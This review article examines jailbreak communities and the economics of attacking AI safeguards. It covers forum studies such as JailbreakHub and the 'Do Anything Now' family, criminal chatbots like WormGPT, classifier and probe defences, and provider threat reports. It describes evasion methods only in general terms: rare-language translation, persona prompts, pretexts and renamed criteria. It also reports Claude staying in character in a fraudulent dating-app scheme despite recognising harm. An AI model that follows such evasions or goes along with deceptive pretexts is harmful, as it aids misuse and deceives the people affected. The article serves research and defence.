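# Jailbreak communities and the economics of attacking AI safeguards

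## What a jailbreak is and which costs matter

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should refuse. ChatGPT or Claude will normally decline to explain how to build a bomb, but may answer if the question is placed inside certain other text. People began trading such texts on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Criminals have since taken up the practice, and AI companies now pay outsiders to attack their models. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to impose export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers against an AI model.

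A safeguard is any measure against misuse of a deployed model, whether it is built into the model, runs alongside it or controls who can log in. No safeguard is perfect, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that full robustness is probably out of reach for any model. The argument is therefore about how much a safeguard costs to break and how much use anyone gets from the result.

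In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in content such as a web page so that the model acts against its user.

### Why a model can be talked out of a refusal

Developers first train a chat model to predict text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of its abilities. Then they train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain kinds of requests. Refusal is a learned tendency, not a fixed rule that the software looks up, and it shares a network with the model's other learned tendencies.

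In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced the failures of safety training to two causes, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The first arises because a model is trained to be helpful, follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, so an attacker can write a request that the model can't refuse without doing badly at the other goals. The second arises because safety training covers a far narrower range of text than the original training, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training didn't cover.

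To test the idea, they built attacks from each principle and ran them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models at the time. The attacks worked. In one control experiment, inverting the instructions that created the conflict led the model to give no forbidden answer to any request in the set. Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two causes.

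Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because scale does not resolve a conflict between objectives and may widen the gap between what a model can understand and what its safety training covered. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a crude filter will miss prompts that only the stronger model can understand.

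### The layers a provider can add

Most large developers now stack several imperfect safeguards, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls defence-in-depth. Providers can change some layers much faster than others, which matters once a jailbreak is circulating.

Refusal training is the slowest safeguard to update. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

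A classifier is a separate model or probe that screens inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes one. Staff list permitted and forbidden kinds of content, a language model generates thousands of examples of each, and the classifier learns from them. One classifier reads the user's request, and another scores the answer token by token as it is generated and can stop it partway. Some answers look harmless unless the classifier has also read the request, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) switches to a classifier that reads both. Another classifier, which uses less compute, runs first and selects the exchanges that need closer inspection.

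Probes are even cheaper. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that checks these numbers for signs of misuse. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas a second model of similar ability could double that cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the probe handles the clear cases and only the doubtful ones go to a language model. Google has put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. A probe depends on the internals of one particular model, so a provider that replaces the model must retrain the probe.

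A provider can retrain a classifier in far less time than the model it guards. Piet and colleagues did so weekly in their experiments, and *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single example of an attack could be enough to block most of its close variants. In practice, the process is slower. Anthropic had a new classifier for the reported Fable 5 jailbreak three weeks after the model's release. The quickest change is to move the threshold at which an existing classifier fires, though a stricter setting also blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company also made an adjustment in the other direction in August 2026, changing that model's safeguards so that they would interrupt far fewer harmless biology questions.

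A patch is any change meant to stop a known jailbreak. Fast retraining helps only after somebody has noticed the attack, and an attacker who keeps quiet can delay discovery for a long time.

Account bans block the person instead of the text. A provider can close an account at once, but how much this hinders an attacker depends on how hard identity checks make it to open another. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring that difficulty in hours. Testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned a tester, the organisers add to that tester's total the time a real attacker would have needed to regain access.

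Almost none of this protects an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Users run it on their own machines, where the developer can't apply a classifier or close an account, and they can train it not to refuse.

### What counts as a success

Some jailbreaks get one answer out of a model and are useless for anything else. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only material that the classifiers block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Piet and colleagues divide it into an exploit that stays the same and a payload that the user swaps in, and the fixed exploit makes the jailbreak worth sharing.

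Studies define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as an unrestricted model would give. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions about weapons and looked for a jailbreak that got answers to all of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues set eight questions, and also counted any attack that got answers to more than five as a "high-risk vulnerability". CNAS uses the term for a text that works across unrelated subjects. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless you know which definition they used.

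The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets a harmful answer. If a tester tries a jailbreak on 50 harmful requests and gets harmful answers to 10, the rate is 20%.

That looks simple, but the figure depends heavily on how many tries each request gets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, one try succeeds 1% of the time and 90 tries succeed about 60% of the time, although the jailbreak itself is no better. The same formula gives an idea of what a ban is worth. A provider that closes the account after ten tries holds this attacker to roughly 10%, at least until the next account. (Real tries are not independent, since some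 requests are harder than others and attackers learn as they go.)

Someone also has to decide what counts as a harmful answer. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a language model graded whether replies were specific and convincing. On one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

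In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude that many comparisons between published attack success rates are unsound. They argue that two rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same thing. They liken the usual practice to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year survival rate.

Even a successful jailbreak can be less useful than it seems, because some ways of disguising a request also confuse the model. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised hard science questions in two such ways, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

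A static attack is a fixed input prepared in advance, while an adaptive attack is one the attacker keeps revising in response to the target's outputs. Testing against old, static attacks makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero.

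### Four quantities

Judging whether safeguards are holding requires four numbers other than the attack success rate, which does not measure the cost of an attack. No single kind of study supplies all four.

The discovery cost is the time and money spent to find one working jailbreak. It can be estimated for expert red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), prize competitions and bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws), because the organisers know what they paid and can estimate the hours. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting hours of effort against harmful requests answered. Using a technique is a separate expense, which Anthropic scores separately in its draft scale for jailbreak severity.

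The next factor is how many people reuse a jailbreak. Studies of forums and criminal markets can count posts, accounts and listings, but only the provider can tell from its logs how many people used what they read. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, identified 803 accounts that had shared jailbreak prompts over about a year. The number of people who copied those prompts without posting may or may not be many times larger.

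A jailbreak's lifespan is how long it works against the deployed system. Observing it requires running the same jailbreak repeatedly against the same service as the provider updates the service. Forum archives instead record how long a text stayed online, and many jailbreaks remain posted after they stop working.

Defenders pay for computing and staff, and they also lose goodwill. Much of that loss comes from safeguards blocking harmless exchanges. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a safeguard blocks. Providers can measure these costs on live traffic, while outside researchers have to rely on public collections of conversations.

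The first three numbers have to be read together. Suppose a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find. If only the finder uses it and a patch arrives the next day, 100 hours of work yield one day of access. If the finder posts it and a thousand people use it for a month, the search time averages six minutes per user. Formal cost models use the same reasoning.

### Who is attacking

Much confusion about jailbreaks comes from treating their users as one group. Hobbyists seem to want the puzzle and the audience, though this is largely inference, since forum studies such as Shen and colleagues' count accounts and posts but don't cover users' motives. Hobbyists are by far the easiest group to study because they publish what they find.

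Other users want something the provider withholds. Shen and colleagues took the forbidden categories for their tests from OpenAI's usage policy, and these included pornography, legal opinions and political lobbying as well as malware. Someone who wants erotic fiction only needs a jailbreak to work on that kind of request, and loses little if the answer is bad.

Paid testers work to a brief. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic require people testing for weapons-related flaws to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and publish nothing without consent. The best jailbreaks these testers find should therefore never appear on a forum, so a lack of forum posts is poor evidence that nobody has found one.

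Criminals want income. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they have already bypassed the guardrails of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. But a jailbreak is only one of their tools and has to compete with the others on price. Criminals also have reason to keep a good jailbreak to themselves or sell it.

People seeking help with mass-casualty weapons are the rarest group and the one that providers spend most effort on. Clymer and colleagues model such a person as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Sharma and colleagues explain that a narrow jailbreak would be of little use to such a novice, who needs detailed help with many separate steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers cannot recruit a sample of these people, so they use skilled testers as stand-ins and assume that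 a novice would do worse.

Evidence about one group may not hold for another, because safeguards are uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, put the time needed to break a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The talk also describes how new models often look robust in their developers' safety reports, but people on Twitter quickly post examples of their toxic output.

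## Who shares jailbreaks and how they spread: studies of forums

Most of what researchers know about hobbyist jailbreakers comes from texts posted on Reddit, Discord and a few websites in 2023. The largest collection, JailbreakHub by Shen and colleagues, holds 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including 1,405 that the people posting them called jailbreaks. No later forum study seems to have tracked accounts and texts for a full year in the same way, so people still rely on these figures.

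### Building the collection

The team chose three Reddit forums: r/ChatGPT, which had 2.3 million members; r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, where people swap prompts of all kinds; and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which then had 13,500 members. They also searched a public directory for Discord servers (chat groups that people join through an invite link) matching "ChatGPT", looked through the 20 largest and found six with channels for collecting prompts. They added three websites (AIPRM, FlowGPT and JailbreakChat) and two existing datasets.

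The researchers mostly relied on users' own tags to identify jailbreaks. They counted any Reddit or Discord post tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", and everything on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and JailbreakChat. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. This is good evidence that people can tell an attempted jailbreak from an ordinary prompt, but it doesn't show whether the attempts worked, which users often argued about in the comments under these posts.

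When Piet and colleagues tried to reuse the JailbreakHub data to train a detector, they had to discard most of it. They began with 3,219 samples marked as jailbreaks, more than the 1,405 in the original paper, and removing duplicates left 2,674. Of those, 1,036 were long, single-purpose role-play scenes, all from FlowGPT, that users had written to get explicit content out of a model. Others were harmless, or were harmful questions with no jailbreak attached. Only about 900, roughly a third, were what Piet and colleagues call universal, meaning that a user could attach any harmful request to them. JailbreakHub is therefore a reasonable record of what people share as jailbreaks, but it overstates how many are reusable.

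Many of the texts are edited copies of one another. To group them, Shen and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance between every pair of jailbreaks, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked any two texts that scored above 0.5, and used a standard algorithm to split the network into 131 clusters with many links inside them and few between them. The paper calls the clusters "communities", but "families" is a clearer name because they are groups of similar texts, not of people.

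The method detects copies and light edits but not the same idea in new wording or another language, so someone who rewrites a jailbreak from scratch appears to have started a new family.

### Regulars and one-time posters

Of the 803 accounts, 632 (78.7%) posted a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted nine each on average. The busiest was a Discord account that posted 36 jailbreaks across three servers over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

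Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. The 28 regular accounts shared nine texts each, or about 250 in total, which is 18% of the collection. One-time posters may have supplied as much as 45%.

The 803 accounts may belong to fewer people, because one person can post under several names. The researchers deliberately did not try to identify anyone, so a person active on both Reddit and Discord would normally count twice. Some of the "one-time" posters may be regulars who often change accounts. Accounts may also post jailbreaks copied from elsewhere, so the 803 is best read as a count of visible sharers, and the number of inventors is probably smaller.

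People also seem to have worked on jailbreaks repeatedly on Discord and to have posted just one on Reddit. The three Reddit forums supplied 425 jailbreaks from at most 351 accounts, or little more than one each. The six Discord servers supplied 469 from at most 210 accounts, and three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks on one server.

Users also seem to have adapted to OpenAI's changes by writing longer jailbreaks. Average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of one), about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prompt. The extra text may not have helped, since the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between a jailbreak's length and its success rate.

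### How a jailbreak travels

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine texts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days from first post to last. Larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, because users repost and adapt what works.

Some of the gap comes from the measurement itself, though, because a family with more posts is likely to have a longer interval between its first and last. If posts fell on random dates through a year, two posts would be four months apart on average, and 24 posts would span about eleven months, even if every text were equally good.

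Quality also seems to have mattered less than Shen and colleagues' explanation implies. They tested 55 texts from the 11 largest families on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and got harmful answers 68.5% of the time. The rate was 64.4% for a random sample of 129 texts from the other families. Even without a jailbreak it was 41.0%, because the test included questions on subjects such as law and political lobbying that ChatGPT would often answer anyway. Texts that succeeded more than 95% of the time were more common in the large families (15 of 55) than elsewhere (16 of 129). So quality probably helps a jailbreak spread, but many effective ones never caught on, and a provider that collects only popular texts will miss them.

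Families of jailbreak prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites last, on average 23 days after the first sighting. The earliest large family, built around the "Do Anything Now" persona, appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. These dates are first sightings within 14 sources, so a prompt may have circulated elsewhere earlier.

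Families that began on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One, which the researchers labelled "Anarchy", reached websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Its last recorded post came 159 days after its first, so it reached Reddit near the end of its run. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which users asked others not to repost the texts on public platforms, for fear of detection. The researchers think the delay may have been intentional.

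This is the best direct evidence that some hobbyists hold jailbreaks back, and it probably understates how many do. The researchers saw these requests only because the servers were listed in a public directory and easy to join. The data would not include a smaller group that admitted only people its members knew, or any jailbreak that stayed within that group.

The main source of new jailbreaks seemed to change in the last months of 2023. Until August, Reddit and Discord had supplied at least 62% of them each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, most notably FlowGPT, where users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model so that visitors could use both at once. Shen and colleagues interpreted this as a migration from forums to websites. However, FlowGPT was also the source of all 1,036 single-purpose role-play scenes that Piet and colleagues removed when they relabelled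 the data. At least part of the shift may have been a rise in erotic role-play, without a comparable move by the people who wrote reusable jailbreaks.

### Votes as a sign of use

A forum post is evidence that one person shared a jailbreak, but not that anyone else used it. JailbreakChat offers slightly more evidence of use because visitors could submit jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. According to Fortune (2023), its founder, Alex Albert, also sent out a newsletter on prompts that had several thousand followers within about two months.

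Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023 and tracked the net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for 76 reusable jailbreaks. Different jailbreaks rose to the top during the year and took a large share of the attention. Users could change their votes at any time, so the researchers treat the net count as a signal of a jailbreak's cumulative success.

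Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people might have used each day, assuming two kinds of user. Novices pick a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes, and experienced users pick with probability proportional to how fast its votes are growing. Suppose one jailbreak has 900 votes and has stopped gaining, while another has 100 and gains 20 a day. A novice would pick the first nine times out of ten, and an experienced user would always pick the second. They drew ten jailbreaks a day, assuming half the users were of each kind.

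The model is plausible, but the even split is an assumption and nobody checked the result against real use. The site also listed the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, which made them the easiest to find and probably brought them more votes. A visitor who upvoted a jailbreak in March had little reason to withdraw the vote after OpenAI patched that jailbreak. Shen and colleagues also report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, so later visitors would have been voting on an ageing list. The votes are good evidence that attention concentrated on a few texts and moved between them over months, but they don't measure the number of users.

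### Why people do it

Forum posts give only indirect evidence of motive. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski asked about it directly in interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and asking each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Eight had a PhD. A few months later, Fortune described the community similarly, as a mix of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

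The interviewees mostly talked about curiosity and fun, and some hoped to reduce the harm that models might do. Few had a settled name for the activity, and only two called it jailbreaking. One compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". They worked by hand and constantly borrowed from each other. They were careful to credit others, and one person who had published a collection of examples insisted that other people had come up with most of them. A few people's Twitter accounts and online collections became references for everyone, including the companies whose models were under attack.

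All the interviewees said they had no interest in causing harm. Inie and colleagues point out that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview, and that they were studying people who shared their methods openly, which excluded criminals who kept quiet. The finding that jailbreakers are not malicious is therefore about the most visible jailbreakers in the first weeks of ChatGPT, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the 803 accounts in JailbreakHub, let alone to people who post nothing. The sample was also overwhelmingly male. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

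Grosse and Ebert (2025) studied ordinary users in a larger survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They started with a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024, about 36% of whom used a chatbot at least weekly, and analysed answers from 906 of these weekly users. Because many people would not recognise the word "jailbreak", they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to make it produce something it had refused.

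A little over a quarter of respondents (231 people) had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, including about two-thirds of those who had noticed a refusal. Their motives split almost evenly between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information, and many people gave more than one. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Women made up 26% of those who had tried, compared with 42% of the full sample.

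If the sample is typical, about one UK adult in eleven was a weekly chatbot user who had tried to get round a refusal, so the people who visibly share jailbreaks are a tiny minority of those who try to get past safeguards. But the survey used a very broad definition and did not distinguish someone who reworded a question once and gave up from someone who pasted in a jailbreak from Reddit. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour. The survey also relied on people's memory and honesty.

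### How common attempts are in chat logs

Conversation logs don't rely on people remembering what they did. Piet and colleagues needed harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. To remove any jailbreaks, they ran the prompts through Mistral, an open-weight model, and read the roughly 1,200 that produced a toxic answer. They found 54 jailbreaks, about 0.27% of the prompts, and kept the remaining 19,650 as harmless.

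The true share in that sample was probably higher, since the count would have missed any jailbreak that failed to get a toxic answer from Mistral. WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's.

Jailbreak attempts can be a minority of conversations even where one would expect them to be common. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combined ordinary chat logs with records from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and from ShareGPT, a site that invited people to post their "wildest ChatGPT conversations". The researchers read a sample from DEF CON and ShareGPT and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do, possibly as preparation for an attack. The paper's automatic counts are less useful because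 they include any conversation in which the user's messages score as toxic. This method would miss a politely worded jailbreak and count a user who was merely rude.

The survey and the logs can both be right because the survey counts people and the logs count prompts. A person who sends a thousand prompts a year and uses three of them to try to get round a refusal is a jailbreaker in the survey, but only 0.3% of the prompts in that person's log are jailbreak attempts. Many people seem to try jailbreaking, but only in a small share of their messages. This is a problem for providers, because a classifier has to find each attempt among hundreds of harmless prompts, and even a small false refusal rate can mean blocking more harmless users than jailbreaks.

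### What has changed since 2023

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had grown to over 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as Shen and colleagues counted. Reddit banned the subreddit that month, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that members got no warning.

The reason for the ban is not entirely clear. The notice on the page cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit. WIRED's article *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* cites the same rule, but also describes users of the forum asking for help with sexualised images of real women. The Star (2025) reports that one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with a deepfake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it, and a spokesperson told reporters that the site bans intimate images made without consent. JailbreakHub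 contains only text, so it does not cover this kind of use.

Other platforms tightened their rules at about the same time. X announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and let it close offenders' accounts. PiunikaWeb reports that GitHub, a site for sharing code, was also removing collections of jailbreaks. The outlet thought this looked coordinated but gave no evidence. Displaced Reddit users were already filling Discord servers. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* links to a 404 Media report on a group that used Telegram, a messaging app, to share ways around the safeguards of xAI's chatbot.

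The most relevant newer forum study finished collecting data before the ban. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored English-language public forums from January to May 2025 and ended up with 198 distinct prompts. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. Because the study did not monitor prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT, the apparent return from websites to Discord and Reddit is uncertain. It also left out r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the obvious Reddit forum to include.

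Gasmi and colleagues tested the prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic and got harmful answers only 2.0% of the time. Prompts from Discord had the highest rate, at 2.8%. Shen and colleagues measured 64% to 69% on GPT-3.5, but the tests are too different for the gap to show that posted jailbreaks have nearly stopped working. Gasmi and colleagues put every prompt through 71 automatic alterations, such as translation and encoding, some of which may have ruined prompts that worked as posted. They also classed 44.9% of the answers as neutral, meaning neither a clear refusal nor clear help. Some of their numbers also conflict. Elsewhere in the paper, they give success rates of 11.3% for low-risk prompts and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones. Since there were no high-risk prompts, the overall rate should lie between those two figures, not at 2.0%.

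They also found that only 16.9% of the alterations had a success rate above 2% on more than one company's models. In 2023, by contrast, the best texts written for ChatGPT also worked on Google's PaLM 2 about 91% of the time. If their finding holds up, it matters more for the economics of sharing than the previous one, because a jailbreak that works on only one company's models is useful to fewer people, and that company can remove most of its value with one patch.

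The 2025 study adds very little about how jailbreaks spread. Its diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms is a hypothetical example, and the researchers collected each prompt once without tracking it afterwards. The split between one-time posters and regulars, the 23-day lag and the requests for secrecy still rest on data from 2023. The general pattern may well still hold, since a new user can post once and leave. The exact figures have probably changed, because the audience has grown much larger and many of the models are different.

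The Reddit ban also makes the question harder to study. Shen and colleagues drew on 168,687 Reddit posts, largely from public archives, but had to find Discord servers one at a time and join by invitation. If more jailbreaks now start on Discord or Telegram, providers may wait closer to 142 days for a public copy, the time one family took to reach Reddit, than the average of 23 days.

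## Criminal markets and the alternatives to jailbreaking

Hobbyists give jailbreaks away, which makes them hard to sell. In 2023, though, sellers on underground forums began advertising chatbots that would supposedly write malware and phishing emails without refusing. The prices buyers paid, and what they got in return, give a rough idea of how much getting past a safeguard is worth to a criminal.

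### Chatbots sold to criminals

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The researchers used 145 search terms related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. After they filtered out irrelevant listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand, 25 advertisements remained, for 14 services from 11 sellers.

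Prices ranged from about $5 to $199, and most sellers charged by the month. The best-known service, WormGPT, cost €109 a month. The researchers traced two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received $28,325 in under two months. The money came in 84 payments, so WormGPT probably had fewer than a hundred customers at those addresses. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT but never received access, and other buyers had the same complaint about WormGPT.

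Lin and colleagues obtained samples of nine services. Two consisted of jailbreak prompts. Of the other seven, six ran on OpenAI models and one on an open-weight model altered not to refuse. Only two of the six seem to have relied on a jailbreak. Three used Davinci-002 or Davinci-003, older OpenAI models that would write malicious code without one, and BadGPT, at $120 a month, appears to have been ordinary GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues class the Davinci models as "uncensored", so their figures for uncensored models are not figures for open-weight ones. All three Davinci services stopped working when OpenAI retired both models in January 2024.

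The researchers also found 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar site, Poe, that could produce malicious content, so people could get something like WormGPT for free. All but two of the chatbots ran on commercial models, and 174 used GPT-3.5, which partly reflects the models the two sites offered.

The products were also poor. When the researchers asked the nine services to write attacks on two known software flaws, 22 of the 50 resulting programs compiled and none worked. In a separate test, 83 online participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Price was not a reliable sign of quality, since a $10 service outperformed BadGPT. These results come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence of what a criminal could do with a current one.

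### What forum users want now

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, identified 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 in a Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums. They read about 3,200 of these closely, then took a smaller sample running to July 2026.

Interest in chatbots built for criminals had been falling since early 2024. Most posts about them asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used one successfully. When one much-publicised service closed, people claiming to be its developers complained about the press coverage and pointed out that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak.

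Many users then jailbroke the mainstream chatbots themselves. This worked for a while, but after late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. Some recommended DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as less restricted than the American ones. Others shared jailbreaks for open-weight models, which no provider can patch, but these models were slow, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse answers.

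Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are a real obstacle for beginners, and the complaints support this. But their evidence suggests that many forum users had little need for a jailbreak. Most cybercrime runs on ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums, and the programming that remains is often generic. Large numbers of users began using Claude for this sort of work from January 2026, and there is no obvious reason for a safeguard to block it. Beginners still struggled, because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong or how to fix it.

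The resale trade has therefore shifted towards ordinary accounts. Users who kept hitting their usage limits wanted cheap premium access, and sellers offered it. In 2026 the researchers saw a marked rise in scams involving fake Claude subscriptions.

All this evidence comes from forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see into invitation-only groups, but argue that if AI had transformed hacking, guides and add-on services would have appeared on the open forums by now. That is a good argument about tools that sellers want to advertise, but it is weaker for jailbreaks, since a criminal who talks about a good one risks losing it.

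The researchers also suggest using prices to measure how well safeguards work. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real woman, or $75 for 90. People will pay for such a service only while mainstream image generators refuse. Early in 2026, xAI's Grok was producing sexualised images of real people for ordinary users, which would have left a seller like this with little to offer. Nobody seems to have tracked these prices over time, though doing so would be fairly cheap.

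### How known misuse got past safeguards

AI companies publish threat reports about people they caught using their models for harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Many of the people it describes got what they wanted without a jailbreak.

One group was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers through third countries. It asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane, and little in any of them would have triggered a classifier that judges one exchange at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient.

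Other people used a false pretext. The dating-app studio, based in China, had Claude play more than 4,700 people in conversations with at least 25,000 users over two weeks, while advertising the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but it stayed in character.

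A pretext can also be very thin. A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged this, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Claude did refuse to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led security forces to act against them.

Sometimes the safeguard allowed the work by design. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Anthropic's biology classifier mostly didn't interfere, because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons of mass casualty. It also could not have determined the intent behind new research. Anthropic does not claim that either researcher meant harm, and it banned both for using Claude from countries where it isn't offered.

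A rival AI developer made the most systematic search for a way past Claude's defences. It wanted Claude's hidden reasoning as training data for its own model. The developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique, and nearly all failed. It then reused the few techniques that worked in a much larger campaign. The developer was trying to copy a product and no weapons were involved, but the economics are those of a universal jailbreak, where many uses justify the effort of one large search.

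### What providers don't see

The number of cases of each kind in the report doesn't show how common each method is, such as whether pretexts are more common than jailbreaks. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it could choose only from cases it had noticed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The report will therefore miss anyone whose jailbreak gets past the classifier and who attracts no other attention, as well as anyone who uses an open-weight model at home.

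The same problem affects larger samples. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. But a request for malware is much easier to spot than a request for a supplier's address, so the true share among people misusing Claude could be much lower.

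Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI points out in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that people may use different models at different stages. A provider that sees a harmless-looking translation request may not know that another company's model wrote the scam.

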